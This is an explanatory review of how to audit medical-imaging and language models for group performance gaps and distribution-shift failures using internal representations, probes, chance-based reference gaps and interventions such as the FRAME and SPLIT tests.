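# Detecting robustness and fairness failures from a model's internal representations

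## What internal representations are and what counts as a failure

Internal representations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes as it turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a paragraph of text, into an answer. Researchers study them for signs that a model works worse for some groups of people than for others, or that it will stop working well once its data change.

Chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients, according to earlier research summarised in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026). Other researchers found that a simple classifier can predict a patient's sex, age and race from such models' internal representations, although clinicians cannot see race in an X-ray. Together, these findings give auditors a reason to check whether the encoded group information causes the errors. It sometimes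 does but often does not, so auditors need a way to tell.

### From an input to a vector

An image classifier consists of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the last two steps. The penultimate layer produces the final list of numbers, or vector, for the image. In DenseNet-121, a common image network, this vector contains 1,024 numbers. The prediction layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease. A detector for fourteen conditions has fourteen sets of weights, all applied to the same 1,024 numbers. Anything about the patient that affects the diagnosis has to pass through that vector, so it is a natural place to look for failures.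 However, the numbers carry no labels, so nobody can point to the one that stands for an enlarged heart, for example.

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, each token starts as a vector from a fixed table, and every layer then adds two updates to it:

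vector after the layer = vector before + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update works on each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds to the vector, researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

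A representation, in the strict sense, is the vector for one input at one layer. Auditors often read the vector at the last token of the prompt. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model in that paper has 32 layers, so a single prompt gives 32 candidate vectors at the last token alone, each with 4,096 numbers, and an auditor has to say which layer a result comes from.

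To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze the model, collect its vectors for many inputs and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute from them, such as the patient's sex. Probes are usually scored by AUROC (or AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Askari and Golnari probed DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and got AUROCs of 0.98 for sex, 0.85 for age group and 0.76 for race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a probe predicted patients' demographics better than three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging, did on the same 480 X-rays.

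Such scores do not require any single feature for race or sex. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that many features, each only slightly correlated with a group, can together predict membership accurately. For the same reason, deleting the "sex" column from a dataset does little to hide sex from a model, which can infer it from the other columns.

### What counts as a failure

A group gap is the difference between groups in a stated performance measure. The measure may be the false-negative rate (the share of ill people whom the model calls healthy), the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people whom it calls ill) or the quality of the model's ranking, measured by AUROC. Askari and Golnari take the largest group as the reference and subtract its error rate from that of every other group. With the image network BiomedCLIP, they found that patients under 40 who had a disease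 received a "no finding" result 17 percentage points more often than the reference age group.

Whether a gap appears can depend on the choice of measure. On CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues found broadly similar AUROCs across racial groups. They then applied a single cut-off to all patients, set to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. For the "no finding" label, where a false positive is an ill patient classified as healthy, the rate among Black patients was three percentage points higher.

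Some researchers instead measure accuracy in the worst-off group. One advantage of this measure is that a developer can't improve it by making the model worse for everyone else, which can close a gap between groups.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and the failure is the resulting drop in performance. Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that every fairness problem has this form. They decide which routes from group membership to the label are unfair, imagine a dataset without those routes, and ask how well the model would perform on it. In one of their examples, software extracts disease labels from radiology reports, less reliably for some languages than others. A model could reproduce those labels perfectly and still misdiagnose the patients whose labels are wrong, and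 ordinary test data would not reveal this because it contains the same labeling errors.

Three formal criteria come up often, and all of them can be computed from a small invented example. A model gives each patient a risk score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and a clinic follows up with everyone who scores 0.8. Each group has 100 patients.

| | Group A, ill | Group A, healthy | Group B, ill | Group B, healthy |
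|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, followed up | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Score 0.2, sent home | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 32 | 68 |

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 50 of 100 in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, so the shares differ by 0.30 and the model fails the criterion.

Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. The model meets neither requirement. It catches 40 of 50 ill patients in group A (0.80) but 16 of 32 in group B (0.50), and it wrongly flags 10 of 50 healthy patients in A (0.20) but 4 of 68 in B (0.06).

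Calibration by group requires that, in each group, the fraction of patients with a given score who are ill equals that score. Among patients who scored 0.8, 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B are ill, which is 80% in both. Among those who scored 0.2, 10 of 50 in A and 16 of 80 in B are ill, which is 20% in both, so the scores are exactly calibrated in each group.

Accuracy is also 80% in both groups. An auditor who compared only accuracy or calibration would find no difference between the groups, even though the model misses a fifth of the ill patients in group A and half of those in group B.

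The conflict arises because group B has less disease, as the bottom row shows. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that when prevalence differs, fitting a good model for each group secures calibration but violates demographic parity and the score-level version of equalized odds. If a model instead satisfies demographic parity by flagging the same share of both groups, its error rate in each group is at least the difference between that share and the group's prevalence, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 0.18. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in a wider argument about the consequences of removing group information from representations.

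So "unfair" is too vague to audit until someone names the criterion and the measure. Even then, a difference between groups on that measure doesn't prove that the model is defective. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ.

### Present, used, harmful

Even when an auditor has found a gap between groups and a probe that decodes the group, three questions remain separate: whether the representation contains group information, whether the model uses it (meaning that predictions get worse or change when someone removes or alters it), and whether that use harms anyone.

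Glocker and colleagues use an example about colours and shapes to distinguish information that is present in a representation from information the network uses. In a simplified version, a network reduces every picture to two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and its prediction layer predicts the colour. The layer gives the colour number a weight of 1 and the shape number a weight of 0, so changing the shape never alters the network's answer. A probe on the same two numbers can still learn the opposite weights and predict the shape perfectly. A successful probe is therefore necessary for showing that the network uses shape, since the network could not use it if it were absent from those numbers, but it is not sufficient.

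Real networks behave similarly. Glocker and colleagues trained probes to predict race from a disease detector's representations and got AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. Probes on a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, got 0.77 to 0.79, and probes on a network with random weights got 0.67 to 0.75. Much of the information the probes pick up is already in the X-ray and survives almost any transformation.

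*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well patient attributes could be decoded from the models' representations, how much disease predictions relied on them, and how much prediction quality differed between groups, using about 230,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital. Sex was the most decodable of 24 attributes, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it from the representations lowered disease-prediction performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode (0.774), yet removing it lowered performance by 0.018. Performance differed across four racial groups by 0.069 on average. Removing race reduced performance by only 0.0015 and, in a direct test, left the gap between groups almost unchanged, so the race information that was removed did not explain the gap. Kim and colleagues attribute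 it mainly to differences between groups in how often findings occur and how they look. These results apply to simple linear classifiers on top of frozen models. A more flexible classifier might use traces of race that remained after the removal.

Showing that a model uses a sensitive attribute doesn't show that the use is harmful either. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, gives the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes much more common with age. If removing age from a model's representations makes its glaucoma predictions worse, the model may have been using age as a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased and giving healthy older patients false alarms. But ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so removing age may also have removed real signs of disease. The drop in performance looks the same in both cases, but only the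 shortcut is a fairness problem.

The three answers can still depend on one another. When Askari and Golnari removed sex, race and age from BiomedCLIP's representations, the 17-point gap for patients under 40 fell to about 5 points. For that model and group, information present in the representations was apparently contributing to a gap that mattered. Finding this out took an intervention, because the probe scores alone would not have shown it.

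### Why look inside at all

The direct way to check for unequal errors is to count them. Internal analysis is useful when counting is impossible or would miss something.

Group labels are often missing. NIH ChestX-ray14, another widely used public dataset, records patients' sex and age but not their race, so nobody can compute a racial gap from a model's outputs on it. An internal method would have to find a slice, meaning a set of inputs that lie together in the representation and on which the model errs more than average. It would also have to describe the slice well enough for a person to recognise what the inputs share. Such a method would replace the group labels, but it would still need correct diagnoses to confirm the errors.

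In other cases the data do not exist yet, because the model has not reached the hospital or country where it will work. An auditor then needs a number that can be computed from existing data and that forecasts failure better than test accuracy does. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for such a number in the penultimate layers of image classifiers. They compared two released versions of each of 20 network designs. The newer version was always more accurate on familiar data, but the older one tended to do better on new data when it spread the images of each class over more dimensions, as the paper defines them, than the newer one did. The new data contained new kinds of objects, so this result does not show whether such a number also forecasts failure on a new population of patients.

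The remaining reason is that a model may process groups of people differently even when its outputs for them are equal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise by taking the average representation of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for beginners' sentences. They then put work-related questions to three open models, adding only that the user was, for example, a woman or a man. Position along the expertise direction varied with the user's stated race and gender, while the reading level of the answers mostly did not. It is hard to judge how firm those differences are, because a caption in the paper reports no significant ones for gender or race without making clear which measure it means. The direction clearly affects behaviour. Adding it to the activations of one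 model, Gemma-2-2B, raised the share of job applicants it recommended hiring from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it cut the share to 25%.

A hidden difference of this kind counts as a warning only if the auditor shows that the measured quantity can change what the model does, as Fuentes and Mueller did by steering, and then finds a realistic task in which the difference between groups reaches the output. The second step is needed because the model treats groups differently only if the difference affects its output.

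Detecting failures from internal representations requires access to the model's internals. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) notes that the most widely deployed speech and audio systems expose neither weights nor representations. An outside auditor of those systems can only submit matched inputs and compare the outputs.

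## Checking that a performance gap is real before explaining it

Every test set contains a limited number of patients, so even a model that works equally well for two groups will almost never score exactly the same on both. Such a gap has no cause in the model, but an auditor who searches for one will usually find something that looks like an explanation, because each representation holds hundreds or thousands of numbers and some of them will usually differ between the groups. It makes sense to work out first how large a gap chance alone could produce.

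### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model's true miss rate is 20% in each of two groups, and the test set includes 200 ill patients from each. The standard error of one group's measured miss rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The two groups' errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. Chance alone would therefore produce an average gap of about 0.8 times that, or 3 points, ignoring which group comes out worse. Only about one test in 20 would show a gap above 8 points. If an auditor finds miss rates of 24% and 17%, chance is a plausible explanation for the 7-point gap.

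With 2,000 ill patients per group, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.013 and the average gap expected by chance falls to 0.01. The same seven-point gap would then be strong evidence of a real difference. Only ill patients count towards a miss rate, so if one patient in ten is ill, the auditor needs 20,000 patients from each group.

Audits often compare more than two groups and report the gap between the best and worst results. Adding groups tends to widen this gap by chance alone, because each one is another opportunity for an extreme result.

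| Ill patients per group | Groups | Average gap from chance | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.035 |

Some audits use far fewer patients than this. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) tested five image networks on 167 skin images from Bogotá and found that all five detected cancer less reliably on darker skin. Even if half of those images had shown cancer, split evenly between lighter and darker skin, each group would have had about 42 cancers. With a true miss rate of 20% in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.07, and a gap above 0.17 one time in 20. Morales-Forero and colleagues take the agreement between the five networks as a sign that the training data caused the gap. It may have, but all five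 networks were tested on the same 167 images, so an unlucky sample could have produced a similar gap in all of them.

### The gap expected from a fair model

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a two-step audit called *FRAME* (Fair-model Reference And Mechanism Evaluation). The first step compares the measured gap with the gap that a perfectly fair model would show on the same test set, rather than with zero, the usual baseline.

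For AUROC, the simulation assumes that every group's true score equals the model's overall score. It draws a score for each group from a normal distribution centred on the overall score. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula sets the width of the distribution from the numbers of ill and healthy cases in that group, so scores for smaller groups vary more. The simulation records the gap between the highest and lowest scores and repeats the procedure 2,000 times. The average of these gaps is the fair-model reference, and the share at least as large as the observed gap estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. For miss rates and false-positive rates, the simulation draws from a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

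Subtracting the reference from the observed gap does not give the true gap. If two groups' miss rates truly differ by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04, chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. The observed gap therefore still averages about 0.20, and subtracting the reference of 0.03 would understate the true gap. A gap below its reference also does not show that a model is fair, because a large difference can go undetected in a small test set.

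Lotfinia and colleagues assembled 702,206 images, of which 650,207 were chest X-rays and the rest were skin and retinal images. They studied 36 encoders, the networks that turn images into representations: 13 released models, one untrained network and 22 that they trained. For their main analysis, they left ten of these encoders unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to each one for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, which gave 130 combinations of encoder and finding.

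The median AUROC gap between racial groups was 0.082, compared with a fair-model reference of 0.034. Between age groups, the median gap was 0.066, compared with a reference of 0.014. The reference amounted to a median of 41% of the observed gap for race and 22% for age. After correction for multiple testing, the race gap was significantly larger than chance would produce in 79 of the 130 combinations, and the age gap was in 116.

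The age gaps were easier to confirm because the groups were larger. The smallest age group typically had 949 positive cases per finding, compared with 136 for the smallest racial group. For "pleural other", a rare category of finding, the smallest racial group had only 20 positive cases in a test set of 125,992 X-rays, and the median race gap of 0.077 was smaller than the reference of 0.083. Chance probably accounts for somewhat more of the gaps than these results suggest, because the calculation treats every image as independent although many patients had several X-rays.

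Randomness in training also affects the measured gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained the same network three times, changing only the random seed, the race gap varied by a median of 0.012 between runs. Nine methods for reducing unfairness had a smaller effect. Among results without a material loss of diagnostic performance, the best for each combination cut the race gap by a median of 0.005. An auditor comparing two models, or one model before and after a repair, therefore needs several training runs as well as enough patients.

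The first step needs only an overall score and the number of cases in each group, so it also works on published results. The team screened 22 studies and found nine that reported enough detail. These nine contained 89 differences between groups across six types of imaging. The team selected the studies deliberately rather than through a systematic search. Of the 89 differences, 41 were significantly larger than chance would produce, and 22 were smaller than their reference.

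Some well-known performance gaps are much larger than chance would produce. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that a chest X-ray model's underdiagnosis rate differed by 0.122 across four combinations of race and sex. The smallest group had 1,152 cases, and a fair model would have shown a gap of about 0.017 by chance. By contrast, a study of tissue slides reported six differences between racial groups in sensitivity (the share of ill patients a model detects), and three of them could be due to chance. The smallest groups had between 9 and 100 slides.

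### Gaps at a threshold and gaps in ranking

Results also depended on the measure. Of 53 published differences in sensitivity or false-positive rate, 40 exceeded their reference, but only one of 36 differences in AUROC did.

Two groups can differ in sensitivity but not in AUROC, or the reverse. AUROC within a group depends only on whether ill patients score higher than healthy patients in that group. Sensitivity also depends on where the scores fall relative to a cut-off, which is usually the same for everyone. Suppose five ill patients in group A score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, while three healthy ones score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. In group B, every score is 0.2 lower. The AUROC is 1 in both groups, because every ill patient outscores every healthy patient in their group. But at a cut-off of 0.55, the model detects four of the five ill patients in group A and only two of the five in group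 B.

A ranking gap arises when the scores of ill and healthy patients overlap more in one group than in the other. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.35 fixes a threshold gap. With a ranking gap, a lower cut-off catches more ill patients only by raising more false alarms, and the model needs better information about that group. The two gaps also require looking for different things inside the model. A threshold gap suggests that something shifts a whole group's scores up or down, while a ranking gap suggests that signs of disease are weaker or harder to read in one group.

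The published results don't establish that unfairness in medical imaging is nearly always a threshold problem. Twenty of the 36 AUROC differences came from a single study of abdominal scans, whose smallest groups had 75 to 127 cases. Lotfinia and colleagues, who had far more data, found race gaps in AUROC beyond chance in most of their 130 combinations. Still, the team's choice of studies doesn't fully explain the contrast between rates and AUROC. In a study of 656 skin photographs that reported both measures, 11 of 16 differences in rates exceeded their reference, while none of the eight differences in AUROC did.

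### Different patients and wrong labels

A gap too large to be due to chance may still arise because one group in the test set contains more patients who are hard to diagnose. Suppose a model misses disease in 10% of ill patients under 60 and 30% of older ones, in both groups. If three-quarters of the ill patients in group A are under 60 but only a quarter of those in group B are, the model misses 15% of cases in group A and 25% in group B, a ten-point gap due entirely to the difference in age.

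The remedy is to compare both groups at the same mix of ages. *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) defines a standardised error of this kind for AI-generated medical images. In words, the calculation is:

standardised error of a group = sum over age bands of (shared weight of the band × the group's error in that band)

When each band gets a weight of one half, both groups in the example have a miss rate of 20% and the gap disappears. Resampling the test set until the groups match serves the same purpose. Either way, the comparison can only cover kinds of patients who appear in both groups, and the auditor has to choose carefully which variables to adjust for. If the model does worse on one group because that group's hospitals use older scanners, adjusting for scanner type would hide a disadvantage those patients face.

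Lotfinia and colleagues checked one such variable, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Race gaps still exceeded their reference among images taken in the same direction, so direction does not fully account for them. Differences between hospitals are a more serious problem in their data. Only two of the six sources of chest X-rays recorded race, and the team placed every patient from the other four in the category "Other". Those four sources supplied 76% of the test images in that category, so the measured race gap partly reflects differences between hospitals.

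Differences in disease prevalence distort some measures, such as accuracy, even when the model's error rates are the same in both groups. If a model misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones in both groups, its accuracy is 87.5% in a group where half the patients are ill and 93.5% in a group where a tenth are. Miss rates and AUROC don't depend on prevalence in this way, but they can still differ if one group's patients tend to have more advanced, and so more visible, disease.

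Wrong labels are harder to deal with because collecting data from more patients does not help. Suppose again that a model misses 20% of ill patients in both groups and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, but that a tenth of the patients labelled ill in group B are in fact healthy. The model correctly clears 95% of those mislabelled patients, and the auditor counts each of these correct results as a miss. Group B's apparent miss rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too high.

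Label errors can also conceal a gap if the model has learned to reproduce them, as in the earlier example of radiology reports in different languages. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) describes a "Biased Ruler" of this kind in a public collection of breast scans. Models that outline tumours do worse on younger patients, which is usually attributed to younger women's denser breasts. But the collection's automatically generated outlines are biased by age, so an auditor who scores a model against them gets a misleading estimate of the gap.

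*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, 2023) recommends ruling out errors in the labels and in the selection of patients before looking for other causes. Some remaining gaps will have little to do with how the model was built. For example, abdominal ultrasound gives more distorted images of obese patients, and changing a model's representations cannot recover details that the scanner did not capture.

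### Changing the representations to test a cause

FRAME's second step applies to gaps that exceed their reference. It changes the representations in a controlled way, refits the disease classifier and measures the gap again. Lotfinia and colleagues applied two such changes to two chest X-ray encoders, RAD-DINO and a DenseNet-121, and averaged the results over three findings.

The first change adds information about race but none about disease. The researchers found the direction in the representation that best separates ill from healthy patients, then picked a random direction at right angles to it. They moved every patient in the largest racial group a fixed distance one way along the random direction and all other patients with a recorded group the same distance the other way:

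new vector = old vector ± distance × random direction

Each group's representations shift together, so the groups move apart while the ill and healthy patients within each group keep the same positions relative to one another. A probe can then tell the groups apart more easily. The AUROC gap between racial groups did not change significantly on either encoder.

That result is less surprising given how a linear classifier uses group information. With fixed weights, it adds the same amount to the score of everyone in a group, which cannot change the ranking within the group. Only refitting the classifier could have changed the AUROC gap, and refitting made no significant difference. Shifting a whole group's scores is also how a threshold gap arises, so the result does not show that group information is harmless when the same cut-off applies to everyone.

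The second change makes the disease information in a representation depend on the patient's racial group. The researchers identified up to 256 directions that help to predict disease, then flattened the representations along those directions for every racial group except the largest. This brought the representations of ill and healthy patients closer together in the flattened groups and left those in the largest group unchanged. On RAD-DINO, the race gap grew from 0.077 to 0.118, and overall AUROC for disease fell from 0.837 to 0.802.

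On the DenseNet-121, removing 256 of its 1,024 dimensions left the overall AUROC unchanged. The remaining dimensions evidently contained the same disease information, so the intervention had not removed it and could not test the idea. The positive result therefore rests on one encoder and three findings. In addition, the largest group was "Other", which included many patients from hospitals that did not record race, so the flattened groups included White patients as well as Black, Asian and Hispanic ones.

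When researchers remove disease information from the representations of some groups only, the model diagnoses those groups less well, as expected. This shows that weaker disease information in some groups is enough to widen a ranking gap. To show that it caused the original gap of 0.077, an auditor would have to find that the unaltered representations already separate ill from healthy patients less clearly in the groups that do worse.

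## How to measure whether groups are separated inside a model

An auditor can measure whether a model separates two groups internally by training a probe to tell their representations apart or by computing a distance between them. Both results depend on several choices, starting with where in the model to look.

### Choosing the layer and combining the tokens

*Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (Pal, Chellappa and Umair, 2025) studied two networks that detect severe thickening of the heart's left ventricle on chest X-rays. In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the representations contained little information about age and sex until the final layer, where the amount rose sharply. In a vision transformer, it rose gradually. An auditor who looked only at a middle layer would have underestimated how much of this information reaches the ResNet's prediction layer. The penultimate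 layer is the natural choice for questions about predictions. Auditors who try every layer should choose one using separate validation data, because the best of many test scores is partly luck.

Pal and colleagues measured the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the attribute. They trained a small network to tell true pairs of representation and attribute from shuffled pairs. This method works for age in years, without age bands, but it gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and is harder to interpret than an AUROC.

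A transformer produces a vector for every token or image patch, but a probe usually needs one vector per input. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, averages the vectors. Averaging can hide a signal that appears at only a few tokens. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to use. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers with 88% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, so the linear probe had found almost nothing, even though the answer could be predicted from the model's vectors.

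### Splitting the data and fitting the probes

The CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used contains 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients, or about three per patient. If scans of one patient fall in both the training and the test set, a probe can score well by linking features unique to that patient with their recorded sex. Glocker and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's scans in the same set. After splitting the data, the auditor rescales each number in the representation using its average and spread in the training set only.

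A linear probe computes a weighted sum, as a model's prediction layer does, so it finds information that such a layer could use. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also detect information that depends on how numbers in the representation relate to each other. Suppose two numbers are always equal in group A (0 and 0, or 1 and 1) and always different in group B. No weighted sum separates the groups, but a nonlinear probe can separate them perfectly. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the group information is present in a form that a linear prediction layer can't use directly. The extra flexibility doesn't always help. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a nonlinear probe scored higher than a linear probe on one transformer (0.969 against 0.961) and lower on another (0.525 against 0.560).

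AUROC is safer than accuracy when groups differ in size. White patients supplied 78% of the CheXpert scans, so a probe that called everyone White would be 78% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. To estimate confidence intervals, Glocker and colleagues used bootstrapping, redrawing the test data 2,000 times with replacement and recording how much the score varied. Redrawing whole patients is best, because three scans of one person contain less information than one scan each from three people. The interval still excludes variation from retraining the network or the probe.

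### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

The next step is to probe a copy of the network with random weights. Much of the information in an image survives random layers, because similar images still tend to produce similar vectors. Glocker and colleagues' probes predicted sex from an untrained DenseNet-121 with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87, depending on the patients' race. On an untrained ResNet-34, the AUROCs were only 0.65 to 0.70, so the baseline needs the same architecture as the audited model.

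Training a model sometimes raises a probe's score a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), the AUROC of a probe on one model of brain recordings rose from 0.691 before the model was trained to 0.793 after. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness scored 0.581 on an untrained network and 0.586 on a trained one. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probes did not detect what it had gained from training.

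Subtracting an untrained model's score from the trained model's score shows how much group information training added or made easier to read. The prediction layer can also use group information that was already in the image, so an auditor who wants to know how much is available to that layer should look at the trained model's full score.

Randomly reassigning the group labels provides a different check. It derives from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the representation or simply learns the task itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, one of 45, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

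selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the representation. The first layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

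The equivalent in a medical audit is to assign each patient a random group and keep it the same across all their scans. If no patient is in both the training and the test set, memorising the training labels doesn't help the probe, and the AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher score suggests that some patients are in both sets. Shuffling labels scan by scan would hide this overlap, because a patient's scans would no longer share a label. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how far the score can differ from 0.5 by chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a probe choosing between three classes had an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and an average of 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one-third expected by chance.

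Neither baseline rules out that the probe is detecting something associated with the group, such as a hospital's scanner. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of inputs, which for X-rays might include the scanner and the direction of the image. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among representations from the same position in a text, so a control probe can still use position but nothing else. An auditor could likewise shuffle race only among patients at the same hospital. Any advantage the real probe has over this control can't come from recognising the hospital.

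Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. The word "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probing method that other tests had rated highly selective scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This count reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to learn. Control tasks remain in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property.

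### Glocker and colleagues' SPLIT test

In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues found that disease detectors' representations could predict race and concluded that the detectors were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues tested whether that conclusion follows. They trained detectors on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, from which they used 183,207 scans. Black patients supplied 7% of the scans in CheXpert and 19% in MIMIC-CXR, and were younger on average than White patients.

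To examine the performance gaps, they first resampled the test scans so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. This removed the three-point excess in Black patients' false-positive rate on the "no finding" label in CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, their rate fell from 0.25 to 0.21, close to the target of 0.20. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). After resampling, the CheXpert detector found 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

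To test whether race could explain what was left, they trained linear probes for race and sex on each frozen detector's penultimate layer, a method they call the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). The table gives the range of AUROCs across racial groups for DenseNet-121 on CheXpert.

| What the network was trained on | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67–0.75 | 0.82–0.87 |
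| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77–0.79 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Disease, in White patients only (race) or men only (sex) | 0.77–0.79 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Disease, in all patients | 0.78–0.80 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Race or sex itself | 0.96–0.97 | 1.00 |

Race probes do about as well on the ImageNet network as on the disease detector. They also do about as well on a detector trained only on White patients, which could not have learned from its training images to associate race with disease. Results on MIMIC-CXR are similar.

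Glocker and colleagues explain the problem with three scenarios, which are easiest to follow with a representation of just two numbers, *x* and *y*.

- **Unrelated tasks.** The network keeps only what it needs for disease, and that says nothing about the group. SPLIT fails.
- **Shared features with different weights.** The disease score is *x* + *y* and the group score is *x* − *y*. Patients at (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same disease score, 2, but opposite group scores, 2 and −2. SPLIT predicts the group perfectly, although group membership has no effect on the disease score.
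- **Shared features and outputs.** Illness and group membership almost coincide in the training data, so *x* + *y* predicts both. SPLIT again predicts the group perfectly, but now anything that raises the group score also raises the disease score.

SPLIT can't distinguish the last two because it throws away the weights that the detector uses for disease and learns new ones. Telling them apart requires looking at the disease scores, or erasing the group information and checking whether the predictions change.

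Glocker and colleagues also trained a multitask network to predict disease, race and sex from one shared representation. They reasoned that if race and sex were informative about disease, learning all three together should affect disease detection. On CheXpert, the network's AUROC for both disease-detection labels was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary detector. Adding race and sex would also change little if the ordinary detector already used them. But SPLIT scored lower on that detector than the multitask network did, by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex, so the detector encoded both less strongly.

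This is weak evidence that the detector ignores race and sex, because even faintly encoded information can shift scores. AUROC also stayed stable while false-positive rates at the cut-off changed. The ordinary DenseNet-121 had a false-positive rate of 0.20 for "no finding" in both sexes, but the multitask version had a rate of 0.23 for women and 0.18 for men. With a ResNet-34 the difference was reversed, at 0.17 for women and 0.22 for men, so the gap between the sexes may reflect chance differences in training.

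### Four distances between groups

The simplest distance is the one between the two groups' average vectors, ‖mean of A − mean of B‖. It misses any difference between the groups that doesn't affect their averages.

Total variation compares whole distributions. In theory, it is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region of the representation space. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, who use it to predict whether balancing the training data will help, estimate it for one number in the representation at a time. They sort the values into 50 bins and compute:

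total variation = ½ × sum over bins of |share of A in the bin − share of B in the bin|

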